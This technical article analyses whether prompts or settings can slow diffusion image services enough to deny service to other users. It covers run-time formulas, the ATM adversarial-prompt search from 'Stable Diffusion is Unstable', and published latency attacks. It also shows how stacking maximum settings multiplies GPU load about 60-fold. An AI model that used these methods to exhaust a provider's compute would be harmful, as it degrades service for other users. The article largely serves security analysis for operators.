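# Generation speed of diffusion models as a denial-of-service risk

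## How a diffusion service spends its time, and what a latency attack is

Diffusion models are neural networks that make images from random noise. The model estimates which part of a noisy picture is noise, and a small piece of software removes some of it. This cycle repeats, commonly 10 to 50 times, until the picture is clean. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used model families, work this way. Many people use these models through a website or an application programming interface (API), where they send a short description, called the prompt, and a company's processors do the computing.

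Each denoising step takes about as long as the last, so the number of steps largely determines how long an image takes to generate and how many users a processor can serve in an hour. The number therefore has some importance for security as well as cost. If a user could write a prompt that made the generator run ten times longer than usual, a few such users might delay everyone else. Whether a prompt can do this depends on which parts of the generation process take the most time.

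### From the queue to the finished image

A request first waits in a queue until a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models, becomes free. In the scheduling system described in *TridentServe* (Xia, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a dispatcher assigns pending requests to GPUs, and each request starts when its GPUs are idle. Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the image, so it includes this wait as well as the run time, which is only the time a processor spends on the request. A request's run time also adds to the latency of the next user waiting for the same GPU.

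Once a GPU is free, a text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. This happens once per request and takes little compute. In the image generators that Xia and colleagues compare, the encoder handles at most 500 tokens (word fragments), while the denoising model may process a sequence of up to 60,000 elements.

The service then draws a block of random numbers and starts denoising. Most current systems work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. *RAPID* (2026), a study of how to stop rivals copying a hosted generator, explains that they do this because high resolutions then take much less computation. In Stable Diffusion 2, the latent has an eighth of the picture's height and width, with four numbers at each position (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, 2025). A 512×512 colour picture, which takes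 786,432 numbers to store, therefore has a latent of 16,384 numbers. After the last denoising step, a decoder expands the latent into a full-size image in a single pass.

Services that screen for forbidden content also run a safety check on the prompt, the finished image or both. *FlowGuard* (2026) instead puts the check inside the denoising loop. It uses a lightweight approximation of the decoder because full decoding at every step would add a lot of computation. The placement affects computation because a check in the loop repeats at every step, while a check on the finished image runs once. The user receives only the finished image, and the latents and the model stay with the provider.

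### Inside a denoising step

To train the model, developers take real images, add random noise of known strength, and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise they added. Generation starts from pure noise and uses the same ability. At each step the network receives the current latent *x*ₜ, the step number *t* and the encoded prompt *c*. In the notation of Xia and colleagues, one step is

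ε*ₜ* = ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*)

*x*ₜ₋₁ = Φ(*x*ₜ, *t*, ε*ₜ*)

Here ε_θ is the network, ε*ₜ* is its estimate of the noise, and Φ is the rule that uses the estimate to produce a slightly cleaner latent. The step index *t* counts down from pure noise to the finished latent *x*₀.

One big denoising step is usually not enough. When the latent is nearly all noise, many pictures are compatible with it, and the network's best estimate is roughly their average, which is a blur. Removing only part of the noise settles the rough layout, so the next estimate can be sharper.

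The rule Φ belongs to the sampler, the procedure that determines which denoising steps to take and how large each one is. The sampler's own arithmetic takes very little time compared with a pass through a network with billions of parameters. But each step calls the network again, so the sampler determines most of the generation time. Many samplers follow a list of steps that the operator fixes in advance, while some set the number of steps as they run.

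A step often needs two passes through the network. The reason is classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes images follow their prompts more closely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LegoDiffusion*, describe how it works: at every step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it. The service then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

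The strength *w* is typically 7.5, according to *SafeGuider* (2025), a proposal for filtering unsafe content. Changing *w* from 7.5 to 15 adds no computation, because it is only a multiplier. Iyengar and colleagues count turning guidance on as a doubling of the denoising work. Their measurements for Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 1024×1024 pixels and 50 steps came close to that, with the energy for a hundred images rising from 387,000 to 753,000 joules. For the much smaller Stable Diffusion 2, at 512×512 pixels and 20 steps, the rise was only 44%, probably because a single pass left part of the GPU idle. Some services run the two passes on separate GPUs, which shortens the wait without reducing the work. Some models have also been trained to imitate guidance in one pass.

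### The run-time formula

Iyengar and colleagues write the computation for one image as the operations for text encoding, plus the number of steps times the operations per step, plus the operations for decoding. In units of time the same sum becomes

run time = fixed overhead + number of steps × time per step

where the overhead covers whatever happens once per request.

*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) provides a check, because it measures run time and energy per image at three step counts. The paper studies providers that quietly replace a certified image generator with a cheaper one, for example by running fewer steps. Its resource table does not name the model, but it was almost certainly Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 512×512 pixels, the only text-to-image model in the paper's step-reduction experiment. The listed GPU is an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip.

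| Denoising steps | Measured run time | Run time from the formula | Measured energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.311 s | 1.311 s (used for the fit) | 354.9 J |
| 10 | 0.701 s | 0.693 s | 204.9 J |
| 5 | 0.384 s | 0.384 s (used for the fit) | 111.4 J |

Going from 5 to 20 steps adds 0.927 seconds, or about 0.062 seconds for each extra step. At that rate, the steps in the 5-step run take 0.309 seconds, and the remaining 0.075 seconds is overhead. Adding the overhead to the estimated time for 10 steps gives 0.693 seconds, about 1% below the measured value. Because of the overhead, halving the steps from 20 to 10 saves slightly less than half the time.

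One data point left over after fitting a straight line is a weak test of the fit, but the much more extensive energy measurements by Iyengar and colleagues support the same pattern. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, energy use grew almost in proportion to the number of operations for all three of the large models they fitted. For FLUX at 1024×1024 pixels, five times as many steps took 4.75 times the energy.

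Running fewer steps lowers image quality, so a provider cannot solve the problem just by running five. In the test by Yao and Juarez, a standard score for how well an image matches its prompt fell from 0.296 at 20 steps to 0.241 at 5.

The time per step varies widely between services, mostly because of the model and the hardware. *Xema* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1 seconds per step for FLUX.2, a model with 32 billion parameters, fitted onto a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. That is about fifty times the figure for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the H200. With all of the model's blocks moved to ordinary computer memory, a common way to save space on the GPU, a step took 8.4 seconds.

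Higher resolution also takes more energy. In measurements by Iyengar and colleagues, a 50-step FLUX image took about 1,340 joules at 256×256 pixels and 7,650 joules at 1024×1024, or 5.7 times the energy for 16 times the pixels. Energy grew more slowly than the pixel count because FLUX processes 512 text tokens along with the image at every step, regardless of image size or prompt length. The total sequence therefore grows only sixfold, from 768 to 4,608 tokens. Qwen-Image, another model in the study, takes a variable number of text tokens, so a longer prompt adds some work. By the study's formula, replacing a 12-token prompt with a 500-token one would lengthen the sequence at 1024×1024 by about 12%.

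Batch size, the number of images a GPU processes together, also affects the time per step. On many computing tasks, a larger batch adds almost no time because it uses idle parts of the chip. Image generation already keeps the chip busy, so a provider cannot offset the time extra work takes by grouping requests. According to *LatentStore* (2026), a storage system for generated images, the time for denoising and decoding grows in proportion to the batch. *Argus* (2025), a system for serving image requests, treats batching as practically ineffective for the same reason.

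Published estimates of the denoising loop's share of the total differ somewhat. Iyengar and colleagues put it above 90% of operations. Xia and colleagues put it above 70% of the time, with 15–30% for decoding, while *LatentStore* describes decoding as orders of magnitude less demanding than denoising. The estimates differ partly because some count operations and others measure time. Xia and colleagues find that memory speed limits the decoder, so it runs longer than its operation count would suggest. Their figures also cover both video and still images. In the timings by Yao and Juarez, everything outside the loop comes to about 6% of a 20-step run, so for still images on a fast GPU, the loop takes nearly all the time.

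The formula does not depend on what the picture shows. Kang and colleagues note that services usually offer a limited menu of models and image sizes. For a given model, image size and number of steps, the GPU carries out the same sequence of operations on arrays of the same size for every prompt. Kang and colleagues rely on this regularity to plan memory use before any real request arrives. Where it holds, a prompt for a crowded street takes the same amount of computation as a prompt for a blank wall.

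### Flooding a server and making each request expensive

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users, or too slow to be useful, by exhausting a limited resource. In the classic form, the attacker sends so much traffic that it uses up network bandwidth or the server's capacity to hold connections. Operators respond by limiting how many requests each sender may make, filtering suspicious traffic and keeping spare capacity.

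*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "latency attack" for any input or other manipulation that raises the work, energy or time a model needs to answer. Some of these attacks use up the model's computation by raising the work per request. A single well-formed input of normal size makes the model do far more work than its size would suggest, so it can pass filters that check only the number and size of requests. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, calls such inputs sponge examples and notes that access to a public API may be enough to use them. In a similar, older attack on regular expressions, a short string makes a text-matching program run an enormous search.

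A latency attack slows down a request. It causes a denial of service only if it deprives other users of service, so a slow request on an otherwise idle machine doesn't count as one.

The usual measure of a latency attack is its amplification factor, the run time of the attacking request divided by that of an ordinary request. The result depends heavily on which request counts as ordinary. Suppose a service runs Stable Diffusion 2.1 on an H200 with 20 steps by default but lets users ask for 50. The formula gives 3.17 seconds for a 50-step request, so its factor is 2.4 against the default request and 1 against another 50-step request. Gu and colleagues recommend comparing an attack's run time with the median for harmless requests that share its model, settings, hardware and load. By that standard, the 50-step request does not count as amplification, though the provider still pays for the extra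 GPU time.

A large factor for one stage can also shrink to a small one for the whole request. If a stage takes a share *f* of the ordinary run time and an attack makes that stage *A* times slower, Gu and colleagues give the overall factor as

1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)

In the 20-step example, the loop's share of the run time is 0.94, so doubling the denoising work nearly doubles the total. The share of everything else is 0.06, and making all of it ten times slower would raise the total by only about half, so an attacker who could choose would target the loop.

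The amplification also has a ceiling, the most work that a single request can cause under the system's design and settings. In the example, the ceiling is 50 steps if nothing else in the request can vary. A system's ceiling may be higher than the most work researchers have observed. In most studies of latency attacks, researchers search for demanding inputs and report the most demanding they found. Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a maximum that somebody has proved or exhaustively established. Some attacks on language models do reach the ceiling, which is the operator's limit on output length, so the resulting amplification factor depends more on that limit than on the attack.

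### What an ordinary user controls

The attacker here is an ordinary user of the service, who writes the prompt and chooses among the available settings, which may include the size and number of images, the number of steps, and whether guidance is on. Some services also offer add-on models, which affect different terms in the formula. Yang and colleagues describe ControlNets, which let a user steer the composition with a reference image. A ControlNet is often about as large as the main model and runs alongside it during denoising, which adds to the work per step. LoRAs, small files that change the style, add no computation to the steps, but the service may have to fetch them first, which adds to the overhead.

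Such a user cannot alter the model's weights, tamper with its training data or interfere with the hardware, though the wider literature on latency attacks covers all three. The user also cannot see the latents, but can time the replies. Gu and colleagues note that attackers without inside access sometimes use timing alone to find inputs that take longer to process, or practise on a similar model of their own. Practising this way is not hard to arrange, because models like Stable Diffusion are openly available. They also argue that an evaluation should count the resources the attacker uses, including those needed to prepare an input and those used in failed attempts. If a slow image takes as many resources from the attacker as from the provider, the attack is much weaker than its amplification factor suggests.

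Assessing each design therefore requires knowing what in the input can change the amount of work, by how much, and what the maximum is.

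## The Stable Diffusion study that named "variability in generation speed"

The phrase "variability in generation speed" comes from a study of why image generators leave things out, although it sounds like a description of run time. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues at the University of Sydney looked for small changes to a prompt that make the main subject vanish from the picture or blend with something else. They mainly used Stable Diffusion, running it for 50 denoising steps, and presented the work at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

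*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023) sorts the failures into patterns. Sometimes one subject takes shape earlier than another and crowds it out, which the paper calls "variability in generation speed". Subjects with similar outlines can also merge, so that a prompt for a salmon and a feather gives a feather shaped like a salmon. Words with two meanings can cause failures too. When "and a ball" is added to "a photo of a bat", the image no longer shows the animal. The version first posted in June 2023 also listed word order among the main patterns, but the conference version moved it to the supplement.

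### How the study defines speed

Measuring how fast a subject forms requires a way to compare a half-finished picture with the finished one. Du and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM), a score that Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004 for judging image quality. SSIM compares two pictures patch by patch. For each pair of patches it takes the average brightness of each (μ₁ and μ₂), the variance of each (σ₁² and σ₂²) and the covariance σ₁₂, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places:

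SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C)(2σ₁₂ + D) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C)(σ₁² + σ₂² + D))

*C* and *D* are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 when one is random noise.

The steps count down to 0, where the picture is finished. Writing x̃ₜ for the picture at step *t*, Du and colleagues define

*s*(*t*) = SSIM(x̃ₜ, x̃₀)

*v*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* + 1)

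and call *v* the generation speed. Step *t* + 1 comes just before step *t*, so *v* is positive when the picture has moved closer to its final form. If the similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.34 in one step, the speed at that step is 0.04.

This definition does not measure speed in seconds. The speeds over a whole run add up to 1 minus the similarity between the initial noise and the final picture. That similarity is close to 0 whatever the picture shows, so the total is about 1 for every subject and the average speed over 50 steps is about 0.02, which the paper does not state. Subjects differ only in when most of the change happens, so a "fast" subject is one that takes shape early in a run of fixed length.

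### The mountain and the peafowl

The paper's main example is a long description of a mountain that ends with the word "peak". When the researchers changed "peak" to "peafowl", Stable Diffusion drew a peafowl and no mountain, although the prompt still contained the word "mountain".

The text encoder was one possible cause. It represents each word in the context of the words around it, so "peafowl" might have distorted the representation of "mountain". To rule this out, Du and colleagues encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the results. Almost nothing of the mountain appeared in the picture. They then measured each subject's generation speed and found a clear difference. They inferred the rule that the picture takes the outline of the faster subject, and the other will not be visible.

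Another of their experiments, which they used to explain merging, is also relevant to the rule. They ran a prompt for a salmon for about eight steps, then switched prompts for the rest of the run. When they switched to "feather", the feather grew inside the salmon's outline, but when they switched to "magician", nothing like a magician appeared. Eight of the 50 steps had apparently fixed the layout firmly enough to prevent a very different subject from forming, which supports the idea that whatever forms first has an advantage.

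To see how widely speeds vary, the team generated 1,000 images of various object classes from the same initial noise and plotted the similarity scores at each step. Early in the run, most images scored near the bottom of the range, but a few were already close to their final form. Late in the run, most were nearly finished, but a few still lagged. The same pattern appeared with LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network detects in them.

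Pictures do settle at different rates, but the evidence that this decides which of two subjects appears in the final picture is weaker. The paper supports this rule with examples and does not count how often the faster subject is the one that appears. SSIM also scores the whole picture, so a plain background could make a subject seem to form quickly. Du and colleagues suggest that slow classes may be more complex.

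### How the attack finds its prompts

The researchers found most of the failures with an automated method, Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM). It starts from a working prompt and searches for replacement or additional words that spoil the picture, while keeping the noun for the wanted object.

Words are hard to search over because there is nothing halfway between "peak" and "peafowl". Gradient descent, the usual way to optimise a neural network, needs quantities that it can change by small amounts. ATM therefore gives every word in the vocabulary an adjustable score ω at each open position and turns the scores into weights with a function called the Gumbel-Softmax:

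weight of word *i* = exp((ωᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ωⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ)

The *g* terms are random numbers that make the search try different words. The generator receives a weighted blend of word representations. As the temperature τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to a single word, and the blend becomes an ordinary prompt.

CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, then classifies the resulting image. The search lowers a margin loss:

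loss = max(0, score of wanted class − highest score of any other class + κ)

The loss reaches zero only when some wrong class beats the right one by the margin κ, which the team set to 30. Every part of the chain is differentiable, so gradients can pass from the loss back through the classifier and the image generator to the word scores. Two further terms keep the prompt inconspicuous. One rewards words that are likely at that position according to a language model, and the other rewards closeness in meaning to the original prompt. Without these terms, the attack succeeded more often on long prompts (91.3% compared with 81.2%), but the similarity between the old and new prompts fell from 0.84 to 0.37.

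For each original prompt, ATM generates 100 images during the search and up to 100 more to test candidate prompts. The attacker needs a copy of the model to do this. The paper gives examples of prompts that also worked on the commercial generators Midjourney and DALL·E 2, but no success rate.

### What the success rates count

Du and colleagues tested 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Short prompts had the form "A photo of" followed by the class name. ChatGPT wrote the long prompts, and people checked them. ATM succeeded on 91.1% of the short prompts and 81.2% of the long ones.

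The criterion for a successful attack was loose. CLIP's top choice for the image only had to be a class other than the wanted one. If the search adds a second object to a prompt and the generator correctly draws both, CLIP may rank the second higher, and the attack counts as a success even though the wanted object is there. A blurred or malformed image can also count. The results include no error rate for the original prompts, so some successes may be ordinary classifier errors.

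Random changes succeeded on 79.2% of short prompts, and the search added only 12 percentage points to that. On long prompts, random changes succeeded 41.4% of the time, and the search nearly doubled that rate. These rates cover all the patterns together, and the paper does not report what share comes from differences in generation speed.

### Later work on missing subjects

Newer models still leave out subjects named in the prompt, and researchers have since found several causes. *DOS (2025)* compared sets of prompts that differed in one respect, such as 20 pairs of objects with similar shapes against 20 with dissimilar ones. Missing or mixed objects were more common when the objects had similar shapes or textures, when the prompt included more objects, and when the objects usually appear against different backgrounds. The difference in usual backgrounds might explain the mountain and peafowl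 example about as well as speed does.

Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, studied FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 at a fixed 30 steps. FLUX got 81% of prompts with two objects right but only 18% of those with six. They also checked whether the objects visible in the model's running estimate of the finished picture matched the final result. They matched only 41% of the time in the early steps, but 96.5% of the time in the middle steps. So whether a subject appears is mostly settled by the middle of the run, which fits the 2023 account.

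The rule that the slower subject disappears fits the evidence less well. In one example from Baek and colleagues, a book emerged at the fourth step and a car at the fifth, and both were in the final picture. Emerging second is clearly not enough to make a subject disappear, though a gap larger than one step might still have an effect. Baek and colleagues also found a signal inside the model that indicates a missing object. With the total number of steps kept at 30, amplifying this signal during the first 15 raised the success rate from 81% to 92% for two objects and from 18% to 40% for six.

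The best recent models rarely omit a requested object. In *GenEval 2 (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025)*, human raters found the requested objects 55% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 99% of the time for Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Models get everything in a prompt right much less often. The best result was 35.8% of prompts fully correct, from Qwen-Image with prompts that a language model had expanded. The failures were mostly due to errors in counts and in the relations between objects.

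*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 deliberately difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model tested, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks scored, and GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%. Image models therefore still often fail to produce the requested content when prompts are demanding, although the specific failure that Du and colleagues described has become rarer.

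### Why this is not a difference in run time

The sampler carries out all 50 steps of a 50-step run whether the peafowl takes its final form early or late. The amplification factor relative to an ordinary request with the same settings is therefore 1.

ATM optimises the classifier's scores, the fluency of the prompt and its similarity to the original. None of these measures time or computation, so the attack does not try to make the generator work longer.

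The phrase "generation speed" is easy to misread because Du and colleagues use it in two senses. Their review of earlier work says that DDIM, a widely used sampler, improves "generation speed" by skipping steps, meaning that each image takes less computing time. In the name of their attack pattern, the phrase refers to how early a subject takes shape. The supplement to *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* reports that the attack worked on 81.2% of long prompts with DDIM and 76.5% with DPM-Solver, a newer sampler. These success rates are also based on what the images show, not on computing time.

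### Could bad pictures still cost more?

Content failures might indirectly increase the provider's work if users retry. The following estimate is an inference, not a result from the study. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of giving a usable picture, and the user continues until one succeeds, the mean number of attempts is 1/*p*. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the mean rises from 1.1 to 3.3, and the provider does three times the work for each satisfied user.

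Real users eventually give up. If they stop after four attempts, the mean number of attempts for *p* = 0.3 is 2.5. This value of *p* is realistic for complicated prompts, given the GenEval 2 results, but many people would reword a prompt that kept failing.

This is a weak attack because each retry is a separate request with an ordinary run time and counts towards any limit on requests. An attacker could send the same number of requests without first searching for a prompt that spoils the picture. The effect would matter more if the attacker could put the bad wording into other people's prompts, for example through a popular template, because those users would then send the retries.

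The situation changes when the service itself retries. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a research system that breaks a prompt into separate requirements, checks each image against them, and edits or regenerates the image until it passes or the system has used the image model 32 times. On the GenEval 2 prompts, this raised an automatic accuracy score from 34% to 71%, but it took an average of 13.6 image model runs per prompt, compared with one for plain generation. A rival system, RAISE, averaged 19.8.

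In this system, a prompt's wording can change how much work it causes. If the checker never accepts an image for a prompt, the system would use all 32 runs, which is 32 times the image-model work of plain generation and 2.4 times the system's own average. GenEval 2 is hard by design, so everyday prompts would probably need fewer runs, which would raise the 2.4 figure. In an audit by Mun and colleagues, the checker recognised only 62% of the requirements that the images met, so some of the extra runs probably went into images that were already right. Each run used only four denoising steps, so the maximum was 128 steps, but a service using the same loop with a 50-step model could reach 1,600.

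Generation speed in the 2023 sense could also affect run time directly if a sampler stopped as soon as the picture settled. This too is an inference, since Du and colleagues did not test such a sampler. If the picture of one subject settled after 20 steps and that of another after 45, the second would take 2.25 times as many steps. The sampler could not use *s*(*t*), which requires the finished picture, but it could measure how much the image changes from one step to the next.

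The prompts that ATM finds would be a poor choice for wasting computing time on such a sampler. The study reports that the faster-forming subject takes over the picture, so the run might end early. An attacker would want a subject that forms slowly, with nothing faster beside it.

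## Generators with a fixed number of steps

If the operator of an image service sets the number of denoising steps in advance, the prompt cannot increase it. A prompt could still raise the run time by making each step slower or by adding to the request's overhead. Its length or subject might conceivably do either.

### Why longer prompts rarely take longer

The text encoder in most image models expects a fixed number of tokens, which is 77 in Stable Diffusion 2. The software pads shorter prompts with dummy tokens and cuts longer ones to fit. The GPU processes dummy tokens like any others, so the prompt "a dog" takes as much computation as a paragraph that fills all 77 places.

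Larger models mostly work the same way. Iyengar and colleagues count 333 text tokens in every denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and a fixed number in FLUX. Qwen-Image is the exception because its number of text tokens grows with the prompt, but a long prompt still adds fairly little computation when the picture is large.

Some software lets users go past the limit. Stable-diffusion-webui, a popular browser interface for running these models, splits a long prompt into chunks of 75 tokens, adds a start and an end marker to each, and encodes the chunks separately. It then passes the results together to the denoising network. A longer prompt does slow down every step in this case, because the network relates each region of the picture to each text token.

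Each extra chunk adds only roughly 1% to the operations in a denoising pass at 512×512 pixels, going by the layer sizes that Iyengar and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion 2. An attacker would need about a hundred extra chunks, or some 5,600 words of prompt, to double the operations. Such a request is easy to spot, and a limit on prompt length stops it.

### Measurements with ordinary prompts

*The Hidden Cost of an Image* (Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether prompts affect the resources needed to generate an image. It measured the energy that 17 openly available models used on a workstation with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. The figures include the processor and memory as well as the GPU. On a single machine doing one kind of work, energy use tends to rise with run time. Each model ran with its default number of steps, because a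 model designed for two steps gives poor images at 50, and vice versa.

To test whether prompt content affects energy use, the team used as prompts the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Each model generated ten images of every class, in random order. The correlation between content and energy use was between −0.042 and 0.036 for all 17 models, and none was statistically significant.

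To test the effect of prompt length, they took 30 of the class names and had a language model expand each into a description of about 33 words. They then cut the descriptions to about 14 words to get a middle length. They ran every prompt at three image sizes, with and without compressing the model's weights to 8-bit numbers, for a total of 9,180 images. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether measurements in one group tend to rank higher than those in another, showed no significant effect of length in any model (lowest p-value 0.16).

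Both results are what one would expect from padding, but the tests are weaker than they look. The test for content uses Pearson's correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise together. Class names are not quantities, and the paper does not explain how it turned them into numbers. If it simply numbered the classes, a correlation near zero means only that energy did not drift up or down along the list, and the test could miss a class in the middle that used more energy than the rest. The accompanying plots are better evidence, because they show that the median energy hardly varies across the 100 class names.

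In the length test, a 33-word description comes to about 45 tokens, which fits within the 77 places available. For any model that pads its prompts, the short and long versions were therefore already the same length when they reached the denoising network. The test confirms that padding works as intended, but it does not cover prompts that exceed the limit or software that splits them into chunks. It also seems to have pooled all the image sizes, which affect energy use enough to hide a difference of a few percent between prompts.

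The choice of model affected energy use far more than the prompt did. Median energy per image ranged from about 310 joules for LCM_SSD_1B, a small model that needs few steps, to 14,700 joules for Lumina. Bertazzini and colleagues put the difference at up to 46-fold. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a 20-fold spread among text-to-image models on the NVIDIA B200, a recent data-centre chip. Model size explained only part of the spread. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28.

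Image size also affected energy use. When Bertazzini and colleagues doubled both sides of the image from 512 to 1024 pixels, quadrupling the pixel count, most models used 1.3 to 4.7 times as much energy. Stable Diffusion XL used 2.9 times as much, while its Turbo version used only 1.3 times as much. Turbo runs very few steps, so fixed overhead probably makes up more of its total.

The three PixArt models used the same energy at 512×512 as at 1024×1024, possibly because the software generates at a preset size and then rescales the result. They used considerably more for non-square pictures, including 768×1024, which has a quarter fewer pixels than 1024×1024. The team suspected that the models had been trained only on square pictures, but did not establish the cause. A service that estimated energy use from the number of pixels would misjudge these models, so operators need to measure each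 format they offer.

### Predicting energy from the settings

If prompts had much influence on cost, a formula that ignored their wording would predict it badly. Iyengar and colleagues fitted such a formula. It starts from an estimate of the operations in one denoising step, adapted from research on language models:

operations per step ≈ *L* × (2*P* + 2*Ldn*)

*L* is the number of tokens in the sequence, including both picture and text. *P* is the number of parameters in the denoising network, *d* is the width of its attention layers and *n* is the number of layers. The text affects the work only through *L*, which padding keeps constant. The second term in the brackets makes the work grow somewhat faster than *L*, but for FLUX at 1024×1024 it is only about 7% of the first term, so the growth is close to proportional.

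Multiplying by the number of steps and images, and by two if guidance is on, gives the total number of operations *F*. The predicted energy *E* is then

log *E* = log *A* + α log *F* + corrections for numerical precision, GPU and image size

where *A*, α and the corrections come from fitting the formula to measurements. An α of 1 would mean that energy rises in exact proportion to the operations. The fitted values for FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image on an A100 lie between 0.97 and 0.99, so ten times as many operations take between 9.3 and 9.8 times as much energy.

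The formula fits very well within a single model. R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, rounds to 1.0 for FLUX and is 0.998 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.994 for Qwen-Image. When the formula was fitted to the three newer models and applied to Stable Diffusion 2, which has an older type of network, it still ranked the configurations well but predicted their energy less precisely.

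These figures suggest that the prompt has little effect on energy use, but they don't rule out a prompt that takes much more energy than usual. Iyengar and colleagues recorded only the total energy for sets of 25, 50 or 100 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. If one caption in a hundred had taken twice the usual energy, the total would have risen by only 1%. The energies for Qwen-Image also spanned a 70-fold range, and over a range that wide, an R² of 0.994 is compatible with typical errors of several percent. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that the choice of captions would make little difference, because most models encode text at a fixed length.

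### Looking for an expensive prompt

Both teams used ordinary prompts, but an attacker would search for the slowest one. If one prompt in 10,000 were unusually slow, a test with 100 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of including one.

Seven searches on 6 December 2026, five of the preprint archive arXiv and two of the wider web, found no report of a prompt that lengthens a fixed-step run. On its own, this is weak evidence that no such prompt exists, since researchers may not have looked for one, or may have looked, failed and not published.

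The way these generators work is a stronger reason to doubt that such prompts exist. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, contrasts computer vision, where the number of operations is usually predefined, with language models, whose answers can grow until they reach a limit. This contrast does not hold for all vision models, since some object detectors do extra work for each candidate object, and attackers have exploited this. A fixed-step generator, however, has neither a list of candidates nor an answer of variable length.

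Gu and colleagues describe two other mechanisms that could apply. In one, an attacker exploits the fact that some specialised chips save energy by skipping the many zeros among a neural network's values. An input that produces fewer zeros takes more energy on these chips, even though the network and the number of steps stay the same. Ordinary GPU software generally does not skip zeros, so the attack would have little effect there. Researchers have tried this attack on image classifiers, which also run a fixed sequence of operations. According to Gu and colleagues, the original experiments found a modest effect, but a later study could not reproduce them and measured at most about 3% more energy.

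The other mechanism is a shortcut inside the network. Some image classifiers save time by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. The DeSparsify attack made small changes to the input that caused three such classifiers to keep every token, which raised the number of operations by 44–100% without changing the answer. If an image generator used a similar shortcut, its time per step could depend on the prompt even with a fixed number of steps. An operator who adds one should therefore test what happens when the shortcut saves no time.

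TrackFlood, another attack in the survey, is a useful comparison because it involved a deliberate search for harmful inputs. It targets systems that detect objects in video and then track them from frame to frame. The detectors always evaluate a fixed number of slots for possible objects. The altered images filled those slots with false detections, and in a stress test with stronger changes to the images, the whole system took up to 13.5 times as long. The detector's own run time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times its normal value. The attack was not designed to slow the detector, so this does not prove that no attack could, but the run time of a fixed computation stayed almost unchanged even with heavily manipulated input.

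Generation times can differ slightly even when the operations are identical. Gu and colleagues mention competition for memory and changes in the chip's temperature, among other causes. An attacker timing replies from a hosted service would have to repeat each prompt many times to distinguish these variations from an effect of the prompt itself, and would also have to account for time spent in the queue.

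### How requested settings multiply

Users have much more influence through the settings. Chung and colleagues note that users can often control the number of steps and the resolution, and the effects of the settings multiply.

This worked example with FLUX uses the A100 measurements by Iyengar and colleagues. The first row below is a modest request, and each later row keeps the earlier changes and adds one more. The last row assumes that four images take four times the energy of one.

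| Request | Energy | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| One image, 512×512 pixels, 20 steps, no guidance | 1,030 J | 1 |
| 50 steps | 2,520 J | 2.4 |
| Guidance on | 5,070 J | 4.9 |
| 1024×1024 pixels | 15,400 J | 15 |
| Four images | 61,600 J | 60 |

Each change at most quadruples the energy, but together they make the last request use 60 times as much as the first, even if the prompt is the same. This is not amplification when compared with requests that have the same settings, but it keeps the GPU just as busy as amplification would.

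The difference in energy use between the largest and smallest requests depends on which settings users can change. If the operator fixed the steps at 50 with guidance on, and users could choose only the size and number of images, the largest request in the example would use 12 times the energy of the smallest. Capping each setting separately can still leave the total high, because a user may request every maximum at once. However, the operator can calculate this total in advance, which is impossible when the amount of work depends on the prompt's content in an unknown way.

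Reference images can add a lot of computation because many editing models append them to the sequence as extra tokens, which the network processes at every step. By the operation formula, one 1024×1024 reference would lengthen a FLUX-sized sequence from 4,608 to 8,704 tokens and roughly double the work per step. Four references would multiply the work by about 5.6. In the example, adding one reference of this size to the largest request would raise the factor from 60 to about 120. Models that shrink references or process them separately would need less computation.

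The same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. Heun, a sampler available in many image programs, runs the network twice for nearly every step, so a user who can choose the sampler may be able to nearly double the computation without requesting more steps. Limiting network passes instead of steps avoids this problem.

If a service offers several models, the choice of model is also a setting. It may matter more than any other setting, given the 20-fold and 46-fold differences between models at their default settings. A service that allows each user the same number of images on every model leaves the most resource-intensive one open to heavy use.

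### When software sets no limit

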